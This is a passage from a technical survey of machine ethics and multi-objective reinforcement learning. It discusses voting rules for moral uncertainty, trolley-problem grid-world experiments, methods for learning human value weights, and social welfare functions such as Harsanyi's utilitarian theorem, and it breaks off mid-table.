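where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the votes stay the same.

In the example with five people on the track, treated as a single decision, both theories have a variance of 26/9 and therefore a σ of about 1.70. The normalised scores are:

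| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological | Total with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Switch | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Switching, the compromise, wins for any utilitarian credence c between 0.25 and 0.75. The original scores give the same range because the two variances happen to be equal, but now the range doesn't change when someone rescales a theory. The Borda count, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories that only rank options, could not produce this compromise. Switching would always get 1 point, against 2c for pushing and 2(1 − c) for doing nothing, so it could at best tie.

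Because the formula averages over states, a theory's vote can grow with the stakes. Consider a simpler trolley problem in which the agent either switches the trolley onto one person or lets it hit X people. If the agent normalised each decision separately, both theories' votes would be equally strong in any choice between two options, whatever the value of X. If it instead averages the variance over values of X between 1 and 10, it switches only when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.84 for X = 2, 0.57 for X = 5, and 0.37 for X = 10.

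The agent also has to learn the Q-values in a particular way. Standard Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action, and here that would mean the best action for whichever theory is learning. But that theory may lose the next vote. In one of the experiments, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. With standard Q-learning, it often told the lie and then failed to push, which both theories consider pointless or worse. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore update each theory's estimate towards

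Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent actually takes there. They call the algorithm Variance-SARSA.

Once the σ values settle, this procedure is equivalent to ordinary learning on a weighted sum of rewards, in which theory i has the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. Variance voting therefore has the same limits as any other linear weighting. It selects switching because switching lies on the convex hull of the available scores. If the components in the ten-hour day example were the verdicts of two theories, it would never select policy B, whatever the credences.

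The σ values may also fail to settle, because they depend on which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case where two theories favour different actions. Each action leads to a state where the theory that favoured it has slightly more at stake, which raises that theory's σ and weakens its vote. The other theory then wins, the agent visits the other state, and the same thing happens in reverse. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability would be stable, and the researchers outline an algorithm that they expect would find it.

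### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds where the agent walks to a switch or to the large man while the trolley approaches. They varied the number of people on the main track between 1 and 10. They also varied the credences during training so that a designer could change them later without retraining the agent.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
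|---|---|---|
| One person or X people | Follows the theory with the higher credence, whatever X is | Needs less utilitarian credence to switch as X grows |
| Push, switch or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing, but never switches | Switches when the credences are similar |
| "Doomsday" action added to the first test | Makes the same choices as before | Does nothing in many cases where it used to switch |

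Nash voting did better when the voters had less information. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the voters did not know the stakes of the second, they saved some of their budget if the first had low stakes. When voters trained without knowing which theory they would face, the agent occasionally switched in the three-way problem. But Nash voting was often unstable, and it never stabilized when an episode contained two three-way problems.

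The doomsday action harms many people, scoring −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, and neither theory ever favours it. In a single decision with five people on the track, an agent using variance voting without this action switches whenever the utilitarian credence exceeds 0.5. Adding the action raises that threshold to about 0.89, because stretching the utilitarian scale to −300 makes the difference between harming one person and harming five look negligible. The agent could delete actions that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if even a tiny credence went to a third theory that favoured doomsday.

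The researchers used toy environments with hand-written moral scores and trained each variant once. Where training was unstable, they showed the result they judged most representative. The experiments are good evidence of how the voting rules behave, since short calculations give the same patterns, but little evidence of how such agents would act in a realistic setting.

### Does Arrow's theorem explain the trade-off?

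Ecoffet and Lehman attribute these flaws to Arrow's theorem, under which any deterministic voting system other than a dictatorship must violate either the Pareto condition or independence. They prove that variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition once training has converged. If one action scores at least as high as another under every theory, and higher under at least one, its weighted total is also higher. The doomsday example shows that variance voting violates independence. They speculate, without a formal proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates the Pareto condition.

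The doomsday test gives this conjecture little support. In a one-off decision between two theories, Nash voting always selects the option preferred by the theory with the higher credence. Once the credences are fixed, that theory is a dictator in Arrow's sense. A dictatorship trivially satisfies independence and also satisfies the Pareto condition, so any violation would have to come from longer episodes or from more than two theories.

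Arrow's theorem also does not strictly apply to variance voting, which uses scores rather than rankings. The doomsday test does not match Arrow's independence condition either, because it adds an alternative instead of changing preferences. But the example is easy to adapt by making the doomsday action always available and changing only its score. If both theories have equal credence and five people are on the track, the agent switches when doomsday scores −10 under utilitarianism and does nothing when it scores −300, although each theory's scores for switching and doing nothing stay the same.

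Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem covers this case, in which each theory assigns cardinal utilities on its own scale. Variance voting ignores the unit and zero of each scale, so Sen's extension applies and some violation of independence is unavoidable. Neither theorem applies directly to Nash voting, because it chooses an action through a game that may have several equilibria. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find, and suggest inferring one from the actions that human experts recommend. With a common scale, expected choice-worthiness satisfies both conditions.

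### Should theories have an equal say?

Variance is one measure of how spread out a theory's scores are. Another is the range, which Lockhart proposed equalising by treating the best option in each decision as equally good under all theories, and the worst as equally bad. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) object that equalising the range favours theories that divide almost all options into two groups. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If the worst options of both theories count as equally bad, a lie is as bad as those ten billion lives. Sophie then may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is one in a hundred million. Equalising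 the variance reduces the problem, because a theory with only two groups of options has a large variance relative to its range.

A geometric argument supports giving moral theories an equal say by equalising the variance of their scores. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on any decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With Euclidean distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal influence means equal variance. If distance instead means the largest difference between the two theories' scores for any option, the same argument supports equalising the range. A second argument, based on voting power, supports equalising variance if one considers how much a theory gains by being decisive, and a different measure of spread if one considers only how often it is decisive.

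The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people and can't be unfair to a theory. If a decision matters little according to a theory, he argues, that theory's vote should carry little weight. MacAskill and colleagues agree when the stakes of two theories are comparable. When the stakes aren't comparable, they reply that there is no fact about which theory has more at stake overall, and that giving the theories equal say is a way of staying neutral.

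Baker argues that normalisation is too neutral. Suppose someone is torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a philosophy of taking it easy. Normalisation gives the two equal influence, although intuitively much more is at stake if Singer is right. A defender could say that this intuition depends on comparing the theories' stakes, and that normalisation is meant only for theories that cannot be compared. But this reply brings back the fanaticism that Baker sees in expected choice-worthiness, where a theory with a minuscule credence can control every decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

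Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to how normalisation handles a series of decisions. In a version of his example, an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn something that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a partisan action, worth 5 according to the newly favoured theory and 1 according to the other, and a safe action, worth 4 according to both. Normalising that decision on its own gives the two theories equal weight before credences are applied, so the agent takes the partisan action. Whichever theory is true, it has a 0.6 probability of becoming the favoured one, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe action is worth 4, so the agent's plan is worse than an available alternative according to both theories.

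Ecoffet and Lehman's formula solves the problem in this example by averaging the variance over both possible decisions. The theories then have the same σ, and the agent takes the safe action. Gustafsson objects to such remedies because they make a choice depend on options that the agent can no longer reach. For a trained agent, adding an unrelated scene to the training environment could change what it does at the trolley switch. That is a real drawback, but it seems less serious than following a plan that every theory rejects.

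Variance also depends on how one counts options. Adding a second way of doing nothing to the three-way trolley problem changes the range in which switching wins to about 0.27–0.77. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid part of this problem by weighting options by their prior probability, so that splitting one option into two leaves its total weight unchanged. Gustafsson replies that adding a new option that duplicates an existing one can still change the result. In the grid worlds, the agent chooses among four directions of movement, several of which often have the same moral outcome, so the formula regularly counts duplicates.

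### Parliaments, plans and context

Some philosophers prefer a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. The larger side has no reason to bargain under a simple majority vote, but it does if a lottery weighted by the credences decides whenever the delegates fail to agree. In the three-way trolley problem, with equal credences, such a lottery between pushing and doing nothing is worth −3 to the utilitarians and −2 to the deontologists. Switching is worth −2 and −1 respectively, so both sides would accept it, as they would at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and 0.75. This calculation doesn't require comparing one theory's scale with the other's. The delegates would have to agree reliably, however. Ecoffet and Lehman warn that an agent that holds such lotteries at every step will eventually carry out a disastrous action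 that only a fringe theory supports.

More recent work has moved away from a single table of scores. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) defines a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, in which each theory can represent the situation in its own way. For example, utilitarianism can use numbers while deontology uses duties. The algorithm plans rather than learns, and it compares plans using the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, a test of whether a decision would still seem defensible in hindsight after each possible outcome. The case study is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

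Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's credences in moral theories should vary with the situation and even with the action being evaluated. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. Whether the insulin saves lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot work out in time. They therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

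Expected choice-worthiness can violate the Pareto condition when credences vary by action. Suppose that actions a and b score 10 and 9 under one theory, and 2 and 1 under another, so a scores higher under both. If the first theory has a credence of 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b, then a gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and b gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which ranks b above a. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears when the groups are combined. They conclude that the fault lies with aggregation methods that ignore context.

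The reversal in the example may be an artefact of where the first theory's scale sets its zero. Subtracting 9 from both of that theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but a then gets 1.9 and b gets 0.5, so the reversal disappears. When credences vary by action, the zero point of each theory's scale matters as well as its unit, so the method needs even more comparability than expected choice-worthiness does. The robot's problem also looks like ordinary uncertainty about facts. A utilitarian could handle it by lowering the expected number of lives the insulin would save, without losing any confidence in utilitarianism.

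Language models are another possible source of moral judgements to combine. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that pools the judgements of several models and then adjusts models that disagree with the collective opinion. For deontology and utilitarianism, the adjustment made one model, Llama2-7B, agree less with the collective opinion. The researchers attribute this to a weak consensus, because most of the models were nearly undecided on these theories before the adjustment.

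## How are values and their weights learned from people?

In the trolley experiments, the programmers wrote the moral scores by hand. To learn them from people instead, a designer has to find out what each value means in the task and how much each person cares about it. Researchers call a value's meaning its grounding, and MORL represents it as a reward function. A person's value system is usually a set of weights on those rewards.

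*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency, which measures travel time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which measures fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, the value with the higher weight.

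The result also depends on the units, as with any weighted sum. If the travel times are in hours, converting them to minutes while keeping the same weights changes the scores to −218 for the city route and about −253 for the motorway, so the driver should now take the city route.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and questions

Demonstrations are often the easiest data to collect, because people produce them in their everyday activities. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, but many rewards meet this condition. For example, if someone always chooses a over b and c, their behaviour is compatible with any ranking of b and c. A designer needs that ranking when a is unavailable or conflicts with another value.

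Comparisons can fill this gap. A person looks at two trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run, and picks the better one. Most methods interpret the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory τ to τ′ is

e^R(τ) / (e^R(τ) + e^R(τ′))

where R(τ) is the total reward of τ. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the model predicts the answers well, as in the training of language models on human feedback.

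A designer can also ask people for their weights directly. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin object in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* that lay users find weights hard to understand and that the agent's behaviour does not change in proportion to them. Doubling the weight on ecology may change nothing, or may change the behaviour much more than the user wanted.

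### Early systems

The Pac-Man experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise learned a constraint from demonstrations but left its weight to the designer. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted Pac-Man to play well without eating ghosts, even though eating a vulnerable ghost earns 200 points in the ordinary game. The demonstrations came from a program that avoided eating ghosts and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward that penalised eating a ghost about four times as heavily as losing the game to one.

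The researchers then trained one policy on the game's points and another on the inferred reward. An "orchestrator" chooses which policy controls Pac-Man at each step. It learns to maximise a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight λ on the inferred reward and 1 − λ on the points. The points policy alone averaged 1,676 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

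With λ at 0.215 or below, the combined agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. This jump is expected with a linear weight, because every ghost brings the same points and the same penalty, so if one is worth eating, the next usually is too. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was vulnerable and the points policy the rest of the time. The method's main advantage is that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment.

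Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (*MORAL*; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns the weights as well. It first infers a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The trained discriminator contains an estimate of the expert's reward.

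MORAL then has to weight these rewards. It starts by treating all non-negative weight vectors up to a length of 1 as equally likely, and repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent on the rewards, using the average of the weights that are still plausible.
2. Show a person two of the agent's trajectories and ask which is better.
3. Use the Bradley–Terry model to make weights that predicted the answer more probable and the others less so.

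To ask fewer questions, MORAL looks for pairs of trajectories where either answer would rule out many weights. Suppose there are two rewards, and the trajectories score (3, 1) and (1, 3). The person's answer reveals which reward matters more to them. If the scores are instead (3, 1) and (2, 0), the first trajectory is better under any weights, so the answer reveals little. MORAL rates each pair by the expected reduction in possible weights under each answer, taking the smaller of the two. At the start, this is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.30 for the second. However, two identical trajectories also score 0.5, the maximum, although comparing them would reveal nothing. In practice, the criterion still worked better than choosing pairs at random.

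Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds with simulated people. In the emergency task, six people are lost in a burning room, and the agent earns its task reward by standing at a fire extinguisher. It learned to rescue people from 50 demonstrations. The simulated person preferred whichever trajectory saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. The comparison method learned a single reward from comparisons alone:

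| Method | Questions | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The difference in the number of questions overstates MORAL's efficiency, because MORAL also used the demonstrations and the task reward, while the other method used only the answers.

In the delivery task, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without stepping on vases. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The simulated person wanted the three activities in a certain ratio, such as 3:1:1. After 25 questions, most of the trained agents came close to the requested ratio. This is a lenient test, because an agent that does each activity once matches 1:1:1 just as well as an agent that does each six times. Agents with more weight on deliveries also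 broke more vases, because breaking vases did not affect the delivery reward.

When the simulated person instead preferred trajectories with more broken vases, the agent given only the two experts' rewards learned to break fewer. Both rewards discouraged breaking vases, so no non-negative weights could encourage it. Requiring non-negative weights protects against a malicious answerer only if every reward in the vector already discourages the harm. Honest mistakes did more damage, as replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones sharply increased the deviation from the desired ratio.

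MORAL takes its rewards from several experts, but a single person answers the questions and so decides how to settle the experts' disagreements. In social choice terms, the experts supply the criteria and that person is a dictator over the weights.

Chaput and colleagues do not ask users for weights. In their simulation, buildings share an electricity grid and have four ethical objectives: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. The user sets thresholds, such as at least 60% of the best possible score on both sustainability and well-being, or 80% on sustainability and 50% on well-being. The agent takes an action that meets the thresholds if there is one. Otherwise the situation is a dilemma, and the user chooses among the available actions. The user also gives a range for each observation to define the context in which the agent will repeat that choice. For example,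 a user who can't stand the cold might put well-being before sustainability only in winter.

In a run of 10,000 steps, the user had to define 42 contexts, most of them near the beginning. Filtering out dominated and near-duplicate actions reduced the choice from 45 actions to about four. The user was one of the researchers, so the run is weak evidence about whether other people would cope. The method also still relies on weights, because the agent finds its actions by exploring under five fixed sets of them. The scores shown to the user are calculated as if the agent will follow one of these sets afterwards, but it will follow the user's choices instead. Ecoffet and Lehman changed their learning rule to avoid this kind of error.

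### Learning the values of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns groundings and weights from many people together. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it, and that people with similar weights form groups. It produces one reward vector for the whole society, and a set of weights and a policy for each group.

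To judge the result, they count the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently, which they call discordance. Three measures follow from it:

- Coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between the learned meaning of a value and each person's own judgements about that value.
- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and those of their group.
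- Conciseness is the smallest discordance between the value systems of any two groups.

Giving everyone a group of their own would make representativeness high, but conciseness would fall to almost zero if two people had similar preferences. The researchers therefore look for the most coherent rewards they can find and then minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

This formula favours representativeness. A solution with scores of 0.95 and 0 gets 0.05, which beats the 0.083 of a solution with 0.90 and 0.20.

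Their algorithm, SVSL-P, first fits rewards, weights and groups to a fixed set of comparisons. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, using the weights of a randomly chosen group, and stores its trajectories.
2. At regular intervals, a random sample of people compare pairs of these trajectories, once for each value and once overall.
3. The algorithm moves each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers. It then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers better, with coherence as the priority.
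4. A neural network that takes the weights as an input learns to maximise the updated rewards, so it can supply a policy for every group.

The researchers tested this on simulated people in two environments. In one, 15 firefighters with five different value systems balance professionalism against proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. The other is a driving environment with achievement, safety and comfort, where 28 people have 14 value systems. One baseline, SVSL, learns rewards and groups from the fixed comparisons only. Another, PbMORL, asks new questions during training but does not learn groups, so the researchers assigned people to evenly spaced weights afterwards. The averages over ten runs were:

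| Environment | Method | Coherence | Representativeness | Conciseness | Largest utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Driving | SVSL | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| Driving | PbMORL | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Driving | SVSL-P | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

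The last column gives the most that a person could lose, whatever their weights, by having to choose among the groups' policies instead of those of an agent trained on the true rewards.

In the first row, SVSL's rewards predicted 92% of the firefighters' overall preferences, but the policies trained on those rewards were useless. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the highest learned reward, including behaviour unlike anything in the data, where the reward may be wrong. People can correct these errors by answering new questions about the agent's own trajectories.

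SVSL-P was clearly better than PbMORL in the firefighter environment, where it found four or five groups, close to the true number. In the driving environment, its coherence was higher, but the difference in utility loss was well within the variation between runs. It merged the 14 value systems there into four to six groups. Sometimes two groups with different weights had the same policy. In the firefighter environment, only 47% of the groups' weights produced policies exactly on the true Pareto front, although most came close.

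The questions are simpler than PbMORL's, because people answer only for themselves and not for arbitrary weights, but there are far too many of them. At the reported settings, a firefighter run has 400 rounds, and in each round 11 of the 15 people each compare 300 pairs. That comes to 88,000 pairs per person, with three judgements per pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions.

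### Weights that behaviour cannot reveal

The companion study of individuals learns a person's weights from demonstrations and each value's grounding from graded comparisons, in which an expert states how much better one trajectory is than another as a number y between 0 and 1. If the grades follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two trajectories' rewards is ln(y / (1 − y)). A grade of 0.73 therefore fixes the difference at about 1, whereas an ordinary comparison is compatible with a difference of any size. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that enough linked grades determine each trajectory's reward up to a constant.

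Few experts could give such grades, so the researchers suggest asking for ratings on a fixed scale instead. This brings back a problem from moral uncertainty, because if raters use the whole scale for every value, the best trajectory under each value gets the same top score and the worst gets the same bottom score. That amounts to Lockhart's proposal for equalising the range.

The algorithm adjusts the weights until the resulting policy has the same occupancy measure as the person's behaviour. This worked almost perfectly in a firefighter environment. In a simulation of route choice on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced drivers' routes but not always their weights. For one simulated driver with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

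The algorithm inferred the wrong weights because fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time behaves much like one who also cares about fuel. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. The mistake would matter if the city opened a slow road that saved fuel, since the agent might take it on behalf of someone who doesn't care about sustainability. Having the driver compare routes where time and fuel conflict would help, but more demonstrations on the old roads would not, because the simulation already gave the algorithm the driver's exact policy.

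### One policy per group, or one for everyone

Before this work on groups, research on combining value systems mostly looked for a single consensus. Lera-Leri (2024) asks which value system an AI system should follow when people differ, as members of a medical team might. The method goes back to Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, and treats the search for a consensus as ℓp-regression. Applied to a single weight, this means choosing the x that minimises

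|x − w₁|ᵖ + |x − w₂|ᵖ + … + |x − wₙ|ᵖ

where wᵢ is person i's weight. A higher p makes large disagreements count for more. (The exponent applies to distances between weights, unlike the one in the welfare functions called p-means, which applies to people's utilities.)

Suppose that the two components in the example of the ten-hour day measure two values. Seven citizens put a weight of 0.2 on the first value, and three put 0.8 on it. The consensus then depends on p as follows:

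| p | Consensus weight on the first value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| ∞ | 0.50 |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, which is the majority's position. With p = 2, it is the mean. As p grows, the consensus approaches the midpoint between the two extremes, however many people are in each camp.

Protecting minorities in this way also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the three citizens each claim a weight of 1, the median stays the same, but the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.44. When p is infinite, just one of them making that claim moves the consensus from 0.50 to 0.60.

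A compromise weight also does not produce a compromise policy. Policy C, with value (0, 10), is best for any weight below 0.5, so raising p from 1 to 10 moves the consensus from 0.20 to 0.49 without changing what the agent does. Policy B, which divides the day, is never chosen. At p = ∞, A and C tie, and one exaggerated report is enough to change the choice to A.

Separate policies avoid this when people can have different outcomes, as drivers can when a navigation system plans their routes. With separate policies, the seven citizens would get C and the three would get A. But the operator of a town's only reservoir can't follow several policies at once. Learning the groups shows what people disagree about, but someone still has to choose a rule for settling the disagreement.

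Grouping can also hide minorities. Because representativeness is an average, getting half of all comparisons wrong for one person in a hundred lowers it by only 0.005. Reporting the worst-represented person's score alongside the average would reveal such cases.

### Where the assumptions fail

The experiments on societies could not test whether people agree on what values mean, because the simulated people all shared the same grounding. Agreement is plausible in some professions, such as medicine. It is harder to reach on fairness, which some people take to mean a balance of give and take and others an equal division of work. If half of a society judges a pair of trajectories one way and half the other, no shared reward can agree with more than half of them on that pair. Low coherence is therefore a useful warning of such disagreement. If designers ignore it, the learned weights may partly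 reflect differences in what people mean by a value. Someone who cares deeply about equal workloads could appear indifferent to fairness because the learned reward for fairness measures something else.

Linear weights can fail even when everyone agrees on what the values mean. Suppose a person compares the policies for the ten-hour day and prefers B to both A and C. The linear Bradley–Terry model fits these two answers best with equal weights, but the agent still chooses A or C, which the person rejected. More answers of the same kind would not help. Both studies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose weights that vary with the context as a next step, so that a driver could favour speed on the motorway and sustainability in crowded streets. But context does not explain the preference for B. Capturing it requires a non-linear function or a way to choose policies directly.

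Most of these methods also assume that a person's preferences stay the same. MORAL gives every answer equal influence, whatever the order, so someone who favours helping people in the first ten answers and cleaning in the next ten ends up with much the same weights as someone who was torn between the two all along. But people are likely to change their minds. Andreoni and colleagues found that subjects tended to switch from fair chances to fair outcomes once they knew how the uncertainty had been resolved.

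Chaput and colleagues hope that users will reconsider their preferences after seeing dilemmas they had overlooked. Their algorithm can accept a revised choice, but users need a better interface for making one, and until then it keeps repeating the old choice. Giving recent answers more influence would let the weights reflect a considered change of mind, but they would reflect a passing mood just as much.

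## Which welfare function should an agent serving several people maximise?

An agent that runs a town's only reservoir needs one policy for all the residents. If each component of its reward vector measures one resident's utility, its scalarisation function serves as a social welfare function, and results from welfare economics apply to the agent.

### Where a planner comes in

Rădulescu and colleagues sort decision problems with several agents by their rewards and their utilities. Rewards are shared if everyone receives the same vector. Suppose that several friends each send a software agent to help choose a holiday. They will all get the same hotel, costs and hours of sun, but each friend may value those things differently. Drivers on a road network have individual rewards, because each driver has their own travel time and fuel costs. The agents may then pursue one utility for the whole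 team or a separate utility for each individual, or a social planner may look for a good outcome for the group. Different methods suit each case:

| | Team utility | Individual utilities | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rewards | Coverage sets | Coverage sets with negotiation, or equilibria | Mechanism design |
| Individual rewards | Not realistic | Equilibria, or coverage sets of best responses | Mechanism design |

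An equilibrium may be bad for everyone. A planner instead ranks joint policies by a welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ) of everyone's utilities. If people report their own utilities, the planner also has to give them a reason to be honest. Mechanism design does this with payments, as in a public tender for road maintenance where only the contractors know their costs. These payments reliably encourage honesty only if the planner can find near-optimal policies and people can state their preferences exactly.

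A single agent that serves several people is in the planner's position, and its scalarisation function is the welfare function W. Even if everyone reports honestly, someone still has to choose W.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result from two premises:

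- Expected utility: each person's evaluation of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so does the planner's.
- Ex Ante Pareto: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

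Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with two people who share fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth b to Bob. The planner's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The argument compares two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails gives both of them coconuts.
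- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so Ex Ante Pareto requires the tosses to be equally good. The value to the planner of the outcome in which both people get the fruit they like must therefore equal the sum of the values of the two outcomes in which only one does. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, Ex Ante Pareto also requires the planner to rank lotteries as Ann does, so giving her the apple is worth w₁a for some weight w₁. Likewise, giving Bob the strawberry is worth w₂b, so giving both people the fruit they like is worth w₁a + w₂b.

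Anyone who cares about equal outcomes can object to the first step, because Ann and Bob win or lose together in the first toss, while the second always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. Non-linear welfare functions have to give up the first of the two premises under SER and the second under ESR.

### What the theorem leaves open

The premises do not determine the weights. Ann's weight could be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on how good the planner thinks it is to give her the banana and Bob the coconut. If each client's utility is the number of hours they receive, the choice of weights therefore decides which client gets the whole ten-hour day.

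Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a further principle, impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if levels of well-being can be compared between people. *Welfarist Control Design* also places Harsanyi's interpersonal comparisons in the weights, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function has a meaning of its own.

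Harsanyi thought that people can compare one person's utility with another's. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket, who will naturally consider which friend would enjoy the concert most. We may misjudge this, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but he argues that the risk of error does not make the comparison meaningless.

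Other papers look for weights that require less comparison between people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from people's preferences over lotteries alone. These weights can't reflect how much each person gains, because doubling someone's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by assuming that each person has a comparable "polar" alternative outside the available options. This still requires a comparison between people, but at their polar alternatives, where it may be easier to make.

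Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank lotteries and may not measure well-being. Suppose that each client's well-being equals the hours they receive, but their utility is the square root of those hours, which makes them risk-averse. Each client then gets a utility of 2 from four certain hours, but an expected utility of only about 1.6 from a coin toss between ten hours and none. Total expected utility is about 3.2 under policy A and 4 under policy B, so a planner who weights the clients equally chooses B and divides the day, although this produces fewer hours in total. The planner satisfies Harsanyi's premises but doesn't maximise total well-being.

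Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but argue that the theorem still links attitudes toward inequality to attitudes toward risk. If people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, the planner should be neutral about its distribution. A designer's choice of what the reward measures, such as hours or their square roots, can therefore matter as much as the choice of W.

### Sums, minimums and products

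Four welfare functions are common in MORL:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average utility, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. With a fixed number of people, it ranks policies in the same order as the sum.
- Egalitarian welfare is the lowest utility.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n). It comes from John Nash's solution to the problem of how two people should bargain.
- Generalised Gini welfare sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and adds them with decreasing weights, so the worst-off person counts most.

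For the ten-hour day, the first three functions give these scores:

| Policy | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
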